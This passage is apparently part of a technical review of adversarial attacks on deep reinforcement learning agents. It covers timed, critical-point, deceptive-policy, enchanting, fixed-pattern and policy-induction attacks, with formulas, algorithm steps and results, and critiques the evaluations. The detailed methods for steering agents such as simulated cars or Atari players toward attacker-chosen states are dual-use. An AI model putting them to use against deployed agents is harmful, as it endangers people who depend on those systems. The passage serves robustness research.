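They start from an exact statement of the problem. For each of the $L$ steps in an episode, a variable $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation and 0 if not. The attacker solves

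$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\ \dots,\ s_L+b_L\delta_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma,$$

where $R_1$ is the expected return from the first step and $\Gamma$ is the number of steps it may attack. There are $2^L$ possible schedules before the limit rules any out, and every perturbation changes the observations that come after it. Lin and colleagues consider the problem too hard to solve directly, so they replace it with two rules of thumb, one for when to attack and one for how.

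The rule for when to attack relies on the preference gap, the difference between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

The attacker perturbs the observation if $c(s_t)\ge\beta$, where $\beta$ is a threshold it sets in advance. For a DQN victim, it first turns the action values into probabilities with a softmax. With the perturbation, the attacker tries to make the victim take its least preferred action.

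Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the victim assigns probabilities of 0.90 to up, 0.06 to stand and 0.04 to down. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.86, so the attacker perturbs the observation to try to make the victim go down. A few steps later the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The gap is now only 0.05, so the attacker waits. In Lin and colleagues' Pong illustration, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, changed the agent's action from up to down and made it lose the point. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward.

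Lin and colleagues varied $\beta$ in five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command) and recorded the smallest share of steps the timed attack needed to lower the return as much as the uniform attack did. This share averaged about 25 per cent. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong.

That 25 per cent is a best case, because it comes from trying different thresholds until one suffices. An attacker facing a new victim wouldn't know the right $\beta$. Unlike $\Gamma$ in the original problem, $\beta$ also doesn't fix the number of attacked steps, because a more confident victim triggers the attack more often.

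The rule also picks steps where the victim's choice tends to be hardest to change. A softmax policy computes its probabilities from scores, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To make down overtake up in the example, the attacker has to overcome a score difference of $\ln(0.90/0.04)\approx3.1$ at the first moment but only $\ln(0.36/0.31)\approx0.15$ at the second. An attacker with a small budget may therefore fail at the steps it chose. Lin and colleagues' budget of 0.007, seven times the smallest that Huang and colleagues found effective in many cases, may have hidden this problem.

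### How well the gap identifies moments that matter

The timed attack assumes that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action only when the others would earn less reward. The results give this some support, since matching the uniform attack with a quarter of the steps would be difficult if the gap in preference carried no information. But Lin and colleagues didn't compare their rule with attacking a random quarter of the steps, and in some games a quarter might be enough whichever steps the attacker chooses. Kos and Song did compare a timing rule with a blind schedule, but their rule was different from Lin and colleagues'.

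For an A3C agent, the gap measures how confident the policy is, not how much reward is at stake. Training can make an agent almost certain of an action that is only slightly better than the rest. In Pong, the gap can also understate the agent's confidence because some actions are duplicates. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that it should move the paddle up, splits this probability equally between the two actions that do so, and gives 0.025 to each of the other four. The gap is then 0.425, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits. Counting the two identical actions as one would make the gap at least 0.85.

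For a DQN agent, the gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. With action values of 1, 0 and 0 and a softmax temperature of 1 (Lin and colleagues' setting), the gap is about 0.36. If every reward were ten times larger, the values would be 10, 0 and 0 and the gap would exceed 0.99, although the choice would matter just as much as before relative to the rest of the game. A threshold that suits one game can therefore be useless in another.

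A more basic weakness is that the gap compares actions as if the attack stopped after this step. In cell 2 of the five-cell corridor, the victim values going right at 0.99 and left at about 0.97, so the gap is about 0.01. In cell 1, right is worth about 0.98 and left is worth 0, because going left ends the episode without reward, and the gap is about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker would strike in cell 1 but not in cell 2. The victim would therefore go right in cell 2, never reach cell 1, and collect its full reward. An attacker that struck in both cells would have kept the victim from the reward with a probability of about 0.89.

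On Breakout, He and colleagues found the timed attack weaker than the one-step method applied at every step when the attacker had white-box access: it left victims with 55 to 58 points, against 34 or 35. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical states. With black-box access the timed attack was stronger, leaving 68 points against about 120. They write that the timed attack is among those that lose the most effectiveness when the attacker has only a substitute model, but in these results it loses very little. The two attacks may also differ in how they compute each perturbation (Lin and colleagues' original timed attack used Carlini and Wagner's method), so timing alone may not explain either result.

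### Predicting the damage before striking

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind PA-AD) objected that the preference gap reflects only the current step. Their critical-point attack predicts the result of each option and strikes only if that result is bad enough.

The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step $t$ of the attack, it then does the following:

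1. It predicts the state $s_{t+M}$ that the victim would reach in $M$ steps if left alone.
2. It lists every sequence of actions that it could try to impose over the next $N$ steps, where $N\le M$.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the state $s'_{t+M}$ that would result if the victim took those actions and then acted normally.
4. It scores each sequence by $|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})|$, where $T$ is a measure of danger chosen for the task.
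5. If a score exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, it perturbs the next $N$ observations to impose that sequence. Otherwise it waits and repeats the process at step $t+1$.

In the driving simulator TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the centre of the road. At step 36 of one drive, no option scored high enough to trigger an attack. At step 64, one option led to serious danger by step 67, so the attacker acted. With three possible actions, the list in step 2 of the method grows from 9 sequences for $N=2$ to 59,049 for $N=10$. The method is practical because it needs to attack so few steps.

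Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that perturbing one step was enough in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout, and they compare this with the 25 per cent of steps that the timed attack needed. The comparison overstates their method's advantage, because Lin and colleagues measured the share of steps needed to match the uniform attack's effect on the return. One crash can end a drive, but a game of Pong lasts until one side has 21 points, so two wrong moves can explain a lost point but are unlikely to explain a lost game. Lin and colleagues also did not test their attack on TORCS or Breakout.

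The attack's success depends heavily on $T$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using predicted reward, which could have been used for any task, but the predictions became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The attacker therefore needs someone who knows the task to define danger. The absolute value in step 4 is odd because, read literally, it would give a high score to an attack that moved a drifting car back to the centre of the road.

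Their second method, the antagonist attack, trains a network to decide at each step whether to attack and which action to impose, using the victim's lost reward as the training signal. It uses neither the prediction model nor the hand-made danger measure. The attack needed fewer than five perturbed steps in four simulated robot tasks. Like SA-RL, it learns an attack's long-term effects from experience, but it has a limit on the number of attacked steps as well as on the size of each perturbation.

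### What a low return reveals about where the victim went

The critical-point attack compares predicted states, which gives some indication of where it is sending the victim. Most of the other attacks here don't make this comparison, and their results are usually reported as a single number, the return. Different behaviours can produce the same return. When Rainbow, under attack, scored no better than a random player, it may have moved at random, stood still in the line of fire or repeated one bad manoeuvre.

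In the corridor, the return gives partial information about the victim's position. In the original version with a limit of three steps, the attacker prevents the reward with probability 0.90 and brings the victim to cell 0 with probability 0.81. If we know only that the victim earned nothing, guessing that it is in cell 0 is therefore right nine times out of ten. In the version with a third action, these probabilities are 0.87 and about 0.58, so the same guess is right only about two times in three. The attack prevents the reward almost as often in this version, but the victim's position is much less certain.

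At the bottom of the scale, the return can reveal much more. If only one trap gives the lowest possible return, every attack that achieves it must have brought the victim to that trap. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this connection to build an untargeted attack out of targeted perturbations. (The survey by Wu and colleagues refers to the same work as You and colleagues'.)

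In two gridworlds, simpler attacks can't cause the worst outcome. In one, the routes to the +1 goal and to a −1 trap pass through the same cell, and both go right from there. An attacker that pushes the victim off its preferred action at every step interferes with "right" in that cell, which helps keep the victim out of the trap. It would do more harm by leaving the observation in that cell unchanged.

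An attacker that may skip steps avoids this mistake, but the other gridworld is meant to show that skipping isn't enough. Whenever the attacker strikes, the victim's policy and the perturbation method determine the replacement action, and Qiaoben and colleagues place the trap in a different direction. They put Lin and colleagues' timed attack in this category, which isn't quite right, because that attack aims for the victim's least preferred action rather than just any different action. Their argument still applies to it if the trap is several steps away, because the victim's preferences don't identify the action that leads there, just as they didn't in cell 2 of the corridor.

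Qiaoben and colleagues' own attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a "deceptive" policy $\pi^-$ in the environment, with no victim involved, to earn as little reward as possible. This policy finds the trajectories that end worst. In the second stage, the attacker chooses the perturbation at each step that makes the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy:

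$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^-(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Qiaoben and colleagues' attack differs from Pattanaik and colleagues' in which action it counts as bad. Pattanaik and colleagues rate each action by what follows if the victim then goes back to playing normally. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic about the attacker's power, and replace it with the optimistic assumption that the victim will keep following the deceptive policy.

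The better assumption depends on the budget. If the attacker can induce almost any action, the victim follows the whole bad trajectory and the optimistic attacker does more damage. With a small budget, the victim may follow only the first part, like a corridor victim that turns left in cell 2 but can't be made to do so in cell 1. Going part of the way to a distant trap may not lower the victim's return, and an attacker that caused the worst immediate mistake would then have done more damage. Qiaoben and colleagues' theoretical guarantee accordingly holds only "under an appropriate noise level". In their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the attack produced the lowest returns in the vast majority of environments, and in several Atari games the return was close to the lowest possible. He and colleagues' Breakout experiments offer some outside support for the general approach.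 TSGE, another attack that relies on a deceptive policy, cut the white-box DQN agent's return from 356 to about 6, slightly lower than the return under AAT.

Although this attack imposes another policy on the victim, the game's rewards determine where the victim ends up, and the attacker doesn't choose the destination. Similarly, SA-RL's robots ran backward because that reduced their return more than anything else the attacker could make them do. If a game had two traps with the same penalty, the deceptive policy could lead the victim to either, and both outcomes would be equally successful as measured by return.

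## The enchanting attack: luring the agent to a chosen state

In the enchanting attack, the attacker chooses a target state $s_g$, in practice a picture of the game screen, for the victim to reach after $H$ steps. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that an attacker guides into a particular obstacle.

The enchanting attack has two steps. The attacker first plans as if it controlled the victim's actions, searching for a sequence of $H$ actions that leads to the target state. It then perturbs the victim's observations to make the victim take those actions.

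### Planning through predicted frames

To plan, the attacker has to know where a sequence of actions would lead. Lin and colleagues train a video-prediction model $M$, a neural network that takes the current frame and a list of actions and generates the frame that should follow them:

$$s^{M}_{t+H}=M(s_t,\ A_{t:t+H})$$

The model learns how the game responds to actions and needs no information about the victim, so an attacker could use one model against any agent that plays the same game. A plan is good if the predicted frame is close to the target picture in $L_2$ distance.

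With three actions there are about $1.2\times10^{19}$ sequences of forty moves, far too many to list one by one as the critical-point attack does. Lin and colleagues therefore sample sequences using the cross-entropy method, a general search technique:

1. The attacker draws 2,000 random sequences of $H$ actions, using a set of probabilities for the action at each step.
2. It predicts the final frame for each sequence and ranks the sequences by distance to the target.
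3. It keeps the best 400 and refits the probabilities to them. If 240 of the 400 begin with "left", the next round's sequences begin with "left" with probability 0.6.
4. After five rounds, it adopts the sampled sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to the target.

Five rounds cover 10,000 sequences, so with $H=40$ the attacker simulates 400,000 moves to choose a single action. An emulator can be paused during the search, but the search would probably be too slow for a game running at normal speed. It can also miss good plans. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, refitting each step separately produces many new sequences that mix the two routes and fail to get past the obstacle.

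After planning a sequence of actions, the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to find a perturbation that makes the victim take the first one. The victim acts on the altered frame, and the game moves to a new state.

### Planning again after every step

The enchanting attack is closed-loop, meaning that after each step the attacker discards the rest of its plan, observes the state the victim actually reached, and reruns the search from there. An open-loop attacker would instead keep trying to induce the actions it planned at the start, in order, regardless of what the victim had done since.

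Lin and colleagues replan after each step in case a perturbation fails. Suppose the plan is "left, left, up", which takes the victim two cells along a wall and through a door. The first perturbation fails, and the victim stays where it is. An open-loop attacker would still induce "left" and then "up", and the victim would walk into the wall one cell short of the door. A closed-loop attacker sees that the victim hasn't moved and plans "left, left, up" again. The victim then reaches the door one step late, which is fine if $H$ allows an extra step.

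Replanning also limits the harm from bad predictions. If an enemy moves in a way the model didn't predict, the next true frame shows where the enemy is, and the next plan starts from there. The predictions should also get easier, because each new plan covers fewer steps.

But replanning doesn't identify which actions the attacker can induce. The planner always assumes full control, so if no perturbation produces the needed action at one junction, the planner may keep choosing the route through that junction even when a slightly longer route would avoid it. Replanning also can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as a lost life, or correct an error that the model repeats in every prediction, which will distort every new plan in the same way.

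### Success at different horizons

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in the same five Atari games as the strategically timed attack. They generated the targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They let the victim play normally for $t$ steps and saved the game. From there they played $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting screen as the target. Then they restored the saved game, attacked the victim for $H$ steps, and compared the final screen with the target.

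They used ten starting points, spread from the beginning of an average-length game to nine-tenths of the way through, and horizons of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps. They expected longer horizons to be harder.

For $H$ below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert, but fell short of that rate in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The paper's abstract reports "more than 70%" without mentioning the limit on the horizon or the two weaker games. The longest horizon tested below 40 was 20, so the paper has no results for horizons between 20 and 40. Its conclusion gives the horizon as "in 40 steps", which leaves it unclear whether the rate at 40 itself was above or below 70 per cent.

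It is also unclear how many trials are behind each rate. If there was one target per starting point, each rate for a given game, victim and horizon comes from ten trials. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Chance is still unlikely to explain success in three games over several horizons, but small differences between the DQN and A3C curves would be weak evidence of a real difference.

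Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to the games' many randomly moving enemies, which make the video model's predictions less accurate. That is plausible, but random enemies could also lower the measured success rate by moving differently after the saved game is restored. The target screen may then be impossible to reproduce, even by replaying the exact actions that created it. Planning with the game emulator instead of the video model would help separate the two explanations. If success stayed low even with near-perfect predictions, the cause would be the targets or the perturbations.

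### What counted as reaching the target

An attack counted as successful if the "normalized Euclidean distance" between the final screen and the target was at most 1, with a normalisation constant "given by the image resolution". Lin and colleagues don't give enough detail to judge how strict this test was.

For greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, the size the victims receive, the largest possible Euclidean distance between two frames is 84 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Dividing that by 84 or by the number of pixels, 7,056, gives at most 1, so every attack would have succeeded. Since many failed, the values presumably ran from 0 to 255. On that scale, dividing by 84 makes the test extremely strict, because an attack would fail if a single pixel were off by 85 grey levels. Dividing by 7,056 makes it extremely lax, since about 11 per cent of the screen could switch from black to white before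 the attack failed. The ball and paddles in Pong cover much less than that, so almost any two Pong screens would match. A 70 per cent success rate would therefore be remarkable if the distance was divided by 84, but close to meaningless if it was divided by 7,056.

Even with a sensible threshold, image distance is a poor measure of what matters in a game. The ball in Pong is a few pixels wide, so a screen where the paddle is about to hit it can look almost the same as one where the paddle is about to miss. A change in the background can also make the distance between two screens large when the victim is in the same place in both.

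The same distance guides the planner, which causes another problem. On a plain background, the distance between two images of a small object stops growing once the object's two positions no longer overlap. By this measure, a ball 5 pixels from its target position is then as far away as one 50 pixels away. The planner therefore gets little indication of progress until the ball is almost at its target.

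### Where the victim would have gone anyway

Some of the random targets probably lay on or near the victim's normal path. At $H=1$, for example, the target is one random action away from the start. One action usually changes the screen very little, so the victim might pass the test without any attack.

The five-cell corridor shows how much this can matter. Suppose an experimenter generates targets by taking two random steps from cell 2. The target is cell 0 a quarter of the time, cell 2 half of the time and cell 4 a quarter of the time. An unattacked victim always walks to cell 4, so it "succeeds" in 25 per cent of trials. Under attack, the success rates are as follows:

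| Target | Share of trials | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Cell 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cell 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| All targets | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The experimenter would report a success rate of 90 per cent, but a quarter of the trials would have succeeded without the attack. The rate for cell 0 is 81 per cent. An attacker with a harmful goal cares about this target because it is the only one that permanently deprives the victim of its reward.

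Random targets are also usually fewer steps away than their horizon $H$, because random moves tend to cancel. After 100 random steps left or right, a walker is typically about 10 steps from where it started. A target generated at $H=100$ may therefore be reachable in about ten well-chosen moves, which leaves the attacker plenty of time to recover from failures.

Lin and colleagues plot one curve for A3C and one for DQN in each game, but they don't report how often a victim reaches the target without being attacked. This would have been easy to measure because they had already saved the game at each starting point. They could have restored it, let the victim play $H$ steps without the attack, and applied the same test. Without that rate, the published curves give only an upper limit on how often the attack itself brought the victim to the target.

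Later work shows why a targeted attack also needs a comparison with untargeted disturbances. *SteerTrace* (2026) tested perturbations on robot models that predict future images together with actions. Baseline perturbations with the same budget sometimes made the robot fail its task but hardly moved its actions toward the attacker's chosen action. The targeted perturbation made the robot fail and also moved its actions toward the chosen one. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) attacks the goal picture that a planning agent receives. In most of its tasks, it moves the object in that picture by about twice the distance that still counts as success, so an agent that reaches the true goal can't easily reach the false one by accident. An enchanting attack could choose its target by the same rule, using the victim's position instead of pixels to measure the distance.

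### Continuous actions and learned dynamics

A robot that sets the force on each joint has no short list of actions from which an attacker can build a plan, as an Atari agent does. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) attacked such agents in four simulated tasks: Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid. The attacker first learns a model of the environment's dynamics, then uses it to find perturbations that bring the agent closer to a chosen failure state. Weng and colleagues report that this worked much better than attacks without such a model, both at lowering performance and at driving agents to unsafe states.

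A follow-up that shares an author with that work gives a formula for one version of the idea. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attack teams of cooperating agents. With only one agent, their problem reduces to

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ d\big(f(s_t,\ \pi(s_t+\delta_t)),\ s_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where $f$ is the learned dynamics model, $s_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure state and $d$ is a distance. The victim sees $s_t+\delta_t$ and picks an action, the model predicts the state that this action leads to from the true state $s_t$, and the attacker measures how far that state is from failure. With continuous actions the whole chain is differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the distance back to the perturbation.

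This fixes a weakness of the enchanting attack. Lin and colleagues' planner can choose an action that the victim will never take, but this formula includes the victim's policy, so the search considers only actions that some permitted perturbation produces. However, the formula accounts for only the next step. If the path to the failure state first leads away from it, for instance around a wall, an attacker that tries to reduce the distance at every step will get stuck, while the enchanting attack's planner could find the detour.

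The dynamics model doesn't have to be very good. Pham and colleagues attacked a simulated four-legged robot whose joints several agents control together. Their attacks worked about equally well whether they trained the model on 200,000 samples in one pass, a million samples in one pass, or a million samples in a hundred passes. But in Seaquest, Lin and colleagues thought that inaccurate predictions had spoiled their attacks. The results probably differ because predicting a robot's joints one step ahead is much easier than predicting a whole screen with several random enemies twenty steps ahead.

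It is less clear how well this kind of attack controls the final state. Pham and colleagues measure the reward the team loses, which doesn't show how close the team came to $s_{\text{fail}}$. In one variant, they search their recorded data for the transition with the lowest reward and use the state it led to as the failure state, rather than choosing one by hand. The failure state is then a means of lowering the return, much like the deceptive policy of Qiaoben and colleagues, so the attack succeeds just as well if the robot falls over in some other way.

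Later attacks still replan after each move. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also learns a dynamics model and scores the next state the model predicts, and it restarts its search from the new observation at every control step.

### A fixed pattern beside the track

All of these attackers change the observation at each step, which requires continuous access to the victim's input. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen state with a single pattern, fixed to the ground before the drive begins. The victim drives a car in CarRacing, a simple simulator that shows the track from above. The pattern is a 25 × 30 pixel rectangle beside the track. It is part of the scene,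 but the car never touches it, so it can affect the drive only through what the victim sees.

The attacker specifies a target picture $o_{\text{target}}$ and looks for the pattern $\Delta o$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\Delta o\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert o_t-o_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the view without the pattern and $T$ is the length of the attack. Because the sum includes every step, an early arrival at the target lowers the loss more than a late one.

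To find the pattern, the attacker runs through the same drive 1,000 times. At each step, it calculates where the pattern would appear from the car's current position, draws it into the view with the right perspective, and lets the victim choose an action. A learned model then predicts the next view, and the attacker measures that view's distance from the target. At the end of each drive, the attacker adds up the distances and uses the gradient of the sum with respect to the pattern to adjust the pattern and reduce this sum.

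The attacker adds random noise to the victim's actions during some drives and trains the prediction model on those drives. Without the noise, the training data would include few views from off the road, where the attack is meant to lead the victim. The attacker also needs white-box access to the victim's policy.

This attack is open-loop because the attacker can't change the pattern once the drive has started. The rehearsals partly substitute for replanning by letting the attacker find a pattern that works from each position the car will pass through, as long as the real drive resembles the rehearsals.

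Buddareddygari and colleagues tested their attack for 25 steps on a straight section, a left turn and a right turn, and compared it with patterns of random pixels. The enchanting attack lacked this kind of baseline. The actions error is the mean squared difference between the victim's actions with and without the pattern.

| Section of track | Actions error, random pattern | Actions error, learned pattern | Change in reward, random pattern | Change in reward, learned pattern |
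|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.70% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.26% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.72% | −32.15% |

On the straight section, a random pattern changed the victim's actions half as much as the learned one by this measure, but it did not reduce the victim's reward and barely changed its path. The learned pattern pulled the car off its normal path in all three cases. The size of the change in actions is evidently a poor measure of control, because small errors in both directions can cancel, while a steady pull to one side adds up.

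Buddareddygari and colleagues say that the car reached the target location but did not perfectly match the target orientation. Their example suggests that it didn't perfectly match the location either. On the straight section, the target picture shows the car completely off the road to the right, but after 25 steps the attacked car was only partly off it.

They then varied $\epsilon$ and the length of the attack on the straight section. A lower loss means the car stayed closer to the target picture.

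| $\epsilon$ | Loss, 15 steps | Loss, 25 steps | Loss, 30 steps | Actions error, 15 steps | Actions error, 25 steps | Actions error, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.093 |

These values of $\epsilon$ are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' 0.007, because the pattern replaces the pixels underneath it. Here $\epsilon$ limits how bright the pattern can be, so even a pattern with $\epsilon=0.1$ can differ greatly from the grass it covers. With $\epsilon=0.1$ over 25 steps, the learned pattern changed the victim's actions exactly as much as a random one did, which suggests that a nearly black rectangle gives the attacker little control over the victim. The main experiments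 used 0.9, which allows almost any pattern. A pattern that bright is easy to see, though a driver might mistake it for a billboard.

For the two brightest settings, the loss fell between 15 and 25 steps and then rose at 30. Buddareddygari and colleagues traced the rise to the pattern leaving the victim's view between steps 25 and 30, after which the attacker could no longer keep the car near the target. For the two dimmest settings, the loss kept falling slightly. Those patterns had barely influenced the car, so their leaving its view probably made little difference.

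The placement of the pattern matters for the same reason. Moving a finished pattern toward the track, without changing its pixels, made the attack work as well as before or better. Moving it away from the track, so that part of it fell outside the victim's view, weakened the attack. The tests covered only the straight section and positions that were off the track and within the scene.

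## Making the agent follow another policy or pursue another goal

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, imagine a self-driving vehicle that carries goods from a seaport to a sorting centre, and an attacker who wants the goods delivered to their own property instead. A single target picture, like the one in the enchanting attack, would be an awkward way to specify this goal, because the attacker has to influence the whole trip but doesn't much care which route the vehicle takes. It is more natural to define a reward for the delivery or supply a policy that already drives there. An attacker who has neither can compare recordings of good and bad attempts, or demonstrate the trip a few times.

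### A new reward for a Pong player

Tretschk and colleagues tried the idea on DQN agents trained to win at Pong. Their attacker's reward $r^A$ is 1 whenever the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's line, wherever the opponent's paddle is, and 0 otherwise. A shot into the corner therefore gives the attacker no reward, even if it wins the point.

The attacker puts a second network, $g_\theta$, in front of the victim. This network receives the true frames $x$ and outputs a perturbation, so the victim sees $x+g_\theta(x)$. Together the two networks turn frames into action values, just as a DQN does, and the attacker can therefore train the pair as one DQN. It freezes the victim's weights $\phi$ and adjusts only $\theta$ to reduce

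$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r^A+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\phi\big(x'+g_{\theta'}(x'),a'\big)-Q_\phi\big(x+g_\theta(x),a\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $x'$ is the next input and $\theta'$ is an older copy of $\theta$ that keeps the training stable. This is the usual gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with the attacker's reward in place of the game's. Training needs white-box access and follows much the same procedure as training a new Pong agent. Afterwards the attacker needs only one pass through $g_\theta$ per step.

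Unlike the enchanting attack's planner, $g_\theta$ learns from what the victim actually does. If the attacker can't make the victim choose "up" in some position, training can find another way to send the ball to the middle, if one exists.

The victims were three agents published by OpenAI, trained on 200 million frames each, and five that Tretschk and colleagues had trained on 80 million each. Each played 40,000 frames from each of five random starts. Without an attack, the victims hit the centre about 100 times, since a good player sometimes aims there anyway. Five new agents, trained from scratch for the centre reward, did far better, and the attacked victims matched them. Because the attacked victims can be compared with both the unattacked victims and the new agents, the result is much easier to interpret than the enchanting attack's success rates.

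The main experiments limited the perturbation's $L_2$ norm to about 2.8, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 28,224 input numbers, changes each by about four grey levels. Tretschk and colleagues describe the change as visible but too small to bother a human player. It covers all four stacked frames, so it also alters the victim's memory of earlier frames, which Hussenot and colleagues consider unrealistic. Higher limits made the results more variable. Tretschk and colleagues suggest that unstable training was the cause, which is likely because a higher limit can't weaken the best possible attack.

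They also tested a simpler attack, adapted from *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. In the original attack, an attacker alters a DQN's observations during training so that the DQN learns the attacker's policy. The adapted attack happens at test time. At each step, one of the agents trained for the centre reward chooses an action, and the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method to try to make the victim take it. Against the five home-trained victims, the action match rate was 86 to 95 per cent and the centre score was about as high as with the perturbation network. Against the OpenAI victims, the match rate was only 49 to 61 per cent and the score was far lower, while the perturbation network still worked.

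Tretschk and colleagues suspect that longer training, or a different schedule of random exploration, made the OpenAI agents more robust. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same agents did pursue the centre reward when the perturbation network attacked them. The simpler attack probably failed partly because it takes only one gradient step, towards an action chosen without regard to the victim. Tretschk and colleagues had already searched for the perturbation size with the highest match rate, so a larger single step would not have helped, but several small steps might have.

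### Copying another agent's moves

If the attacker already has a policy that behaves as it wants, it can skip the new reward and make the victim copy that policy move by move. In Hussenot and colleagues' attack, the target policy looks at the true frames and picks an action $a^{\text{adv}}$. The attacker then searches for a change $\eta$ to the newest frame $o_t$ that makes the victim pick the same action:

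$$\min_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ -\ln\pi\big(a^{\text{adv}}\mid \tilde o_{t-3},\tilde o_{t-2},\tilde o_{t-1},\,o_t+\eta\big)$$

The tildes mark frames the attacker altered earlier that are still in the victim's stack. The attack is closed-loop because the target policy chooses each action from the game's current true state.

The victim was a DQN agent and the target policy was Rainbow, in games where Rainbow scores higher, so a successful attack would help the victim. This makes a good test because a rise to Rainbow's level is hard to explain unless the victim is playing like Rainbow, whereas almost any disturbance can lower a score.

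In Space Invaders, a budget of about 1.5 grey levels raised the DQN agent's average score almost to Rainbow's, and in Air Raid 0.5 was enough. Hussenot and colleagues' untargeted attacks generally needed only about 0.2 to reduce an agent to random play, so making the agent copy Rainbow took a budget several times larger. The best scores came from games in which the victim took the same action as Rainbow on more than 95 per cent of steps.

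A match rate like that includes steps on which the two policies would have agreed anyway, so it doesn't directly measure the attacker's influence. Suppose they agree on 40 per cent of steps without an attack, and an attack that never disturbs this agreement raises the match rate to 85 per cent. In every hundred steps, the attack has then produced a match on 45 of the 60 where the policies would have disagreed, or 75 per cent. At a match rate of 95 per cent, it has done so on 55 of the 60, or about 92 per cent.

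Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained DQN networks with random weights. A perturbation budget of 5 grey levels was enough for these networks to reach Rainbow's score in Space Invaders, and a budget of 10 was enough in HERO, a platform game. The networks had no skill of their own, but the attacker's perturbations made them follow Rainbow's strategy.

### One mask per action

Computing a new perturbation for every frame may be too slow for a game running at normal speed. Hussenot and colleagues therefore computed one fixed mask for each action in advance. The "left" mask is meant to make the victim go left whatever is on the screen. During the game, the attacker only has to run the target policy and add the mask for the action it selects. The same masks would work for a different target policy, because each was made to induce one action regardless of the policy.

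To compute the mask $\eta_a$ for action $a$, the attacker collects recorded games and minimises an average over their frames:

$$\min_{\eta_a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\pi\big(a\mid o_{t-3:t-1}+u,\ o_t+\eta_a\big)+\alpha\lVert\eta_a\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The second term keeps the mask small, and $\alpha$ sets how much size matters. The random noise $u$, of up to 50 grey levels per pixel, stands in for the masks on the three earlier frames. The attacker can't know in advance which masks those will be, so it trains $\eta_a$ to work under many disturbances. Half of the 50 recorded games come from the victim and half from Rainbow, because a successfully attacked victim will see screens that Rainbow usually sees.

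With these masks, the DQN agent matched Rainbow's action on more than 95 per cent of steps and reached Rainbow's score in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The masks are much larger than the per-frame perturbations. One changes some pixels by as much as 75 grey levels, and its $L_2$ norm is 352.6, almost three times that of a uniform change of 1.5 levels on an 84 × 84 screen. Most of its pixels are close to zero, though. Hussenot and colleagues argue that a person could play just as well with the mask on the screen, but they don't report testing this.

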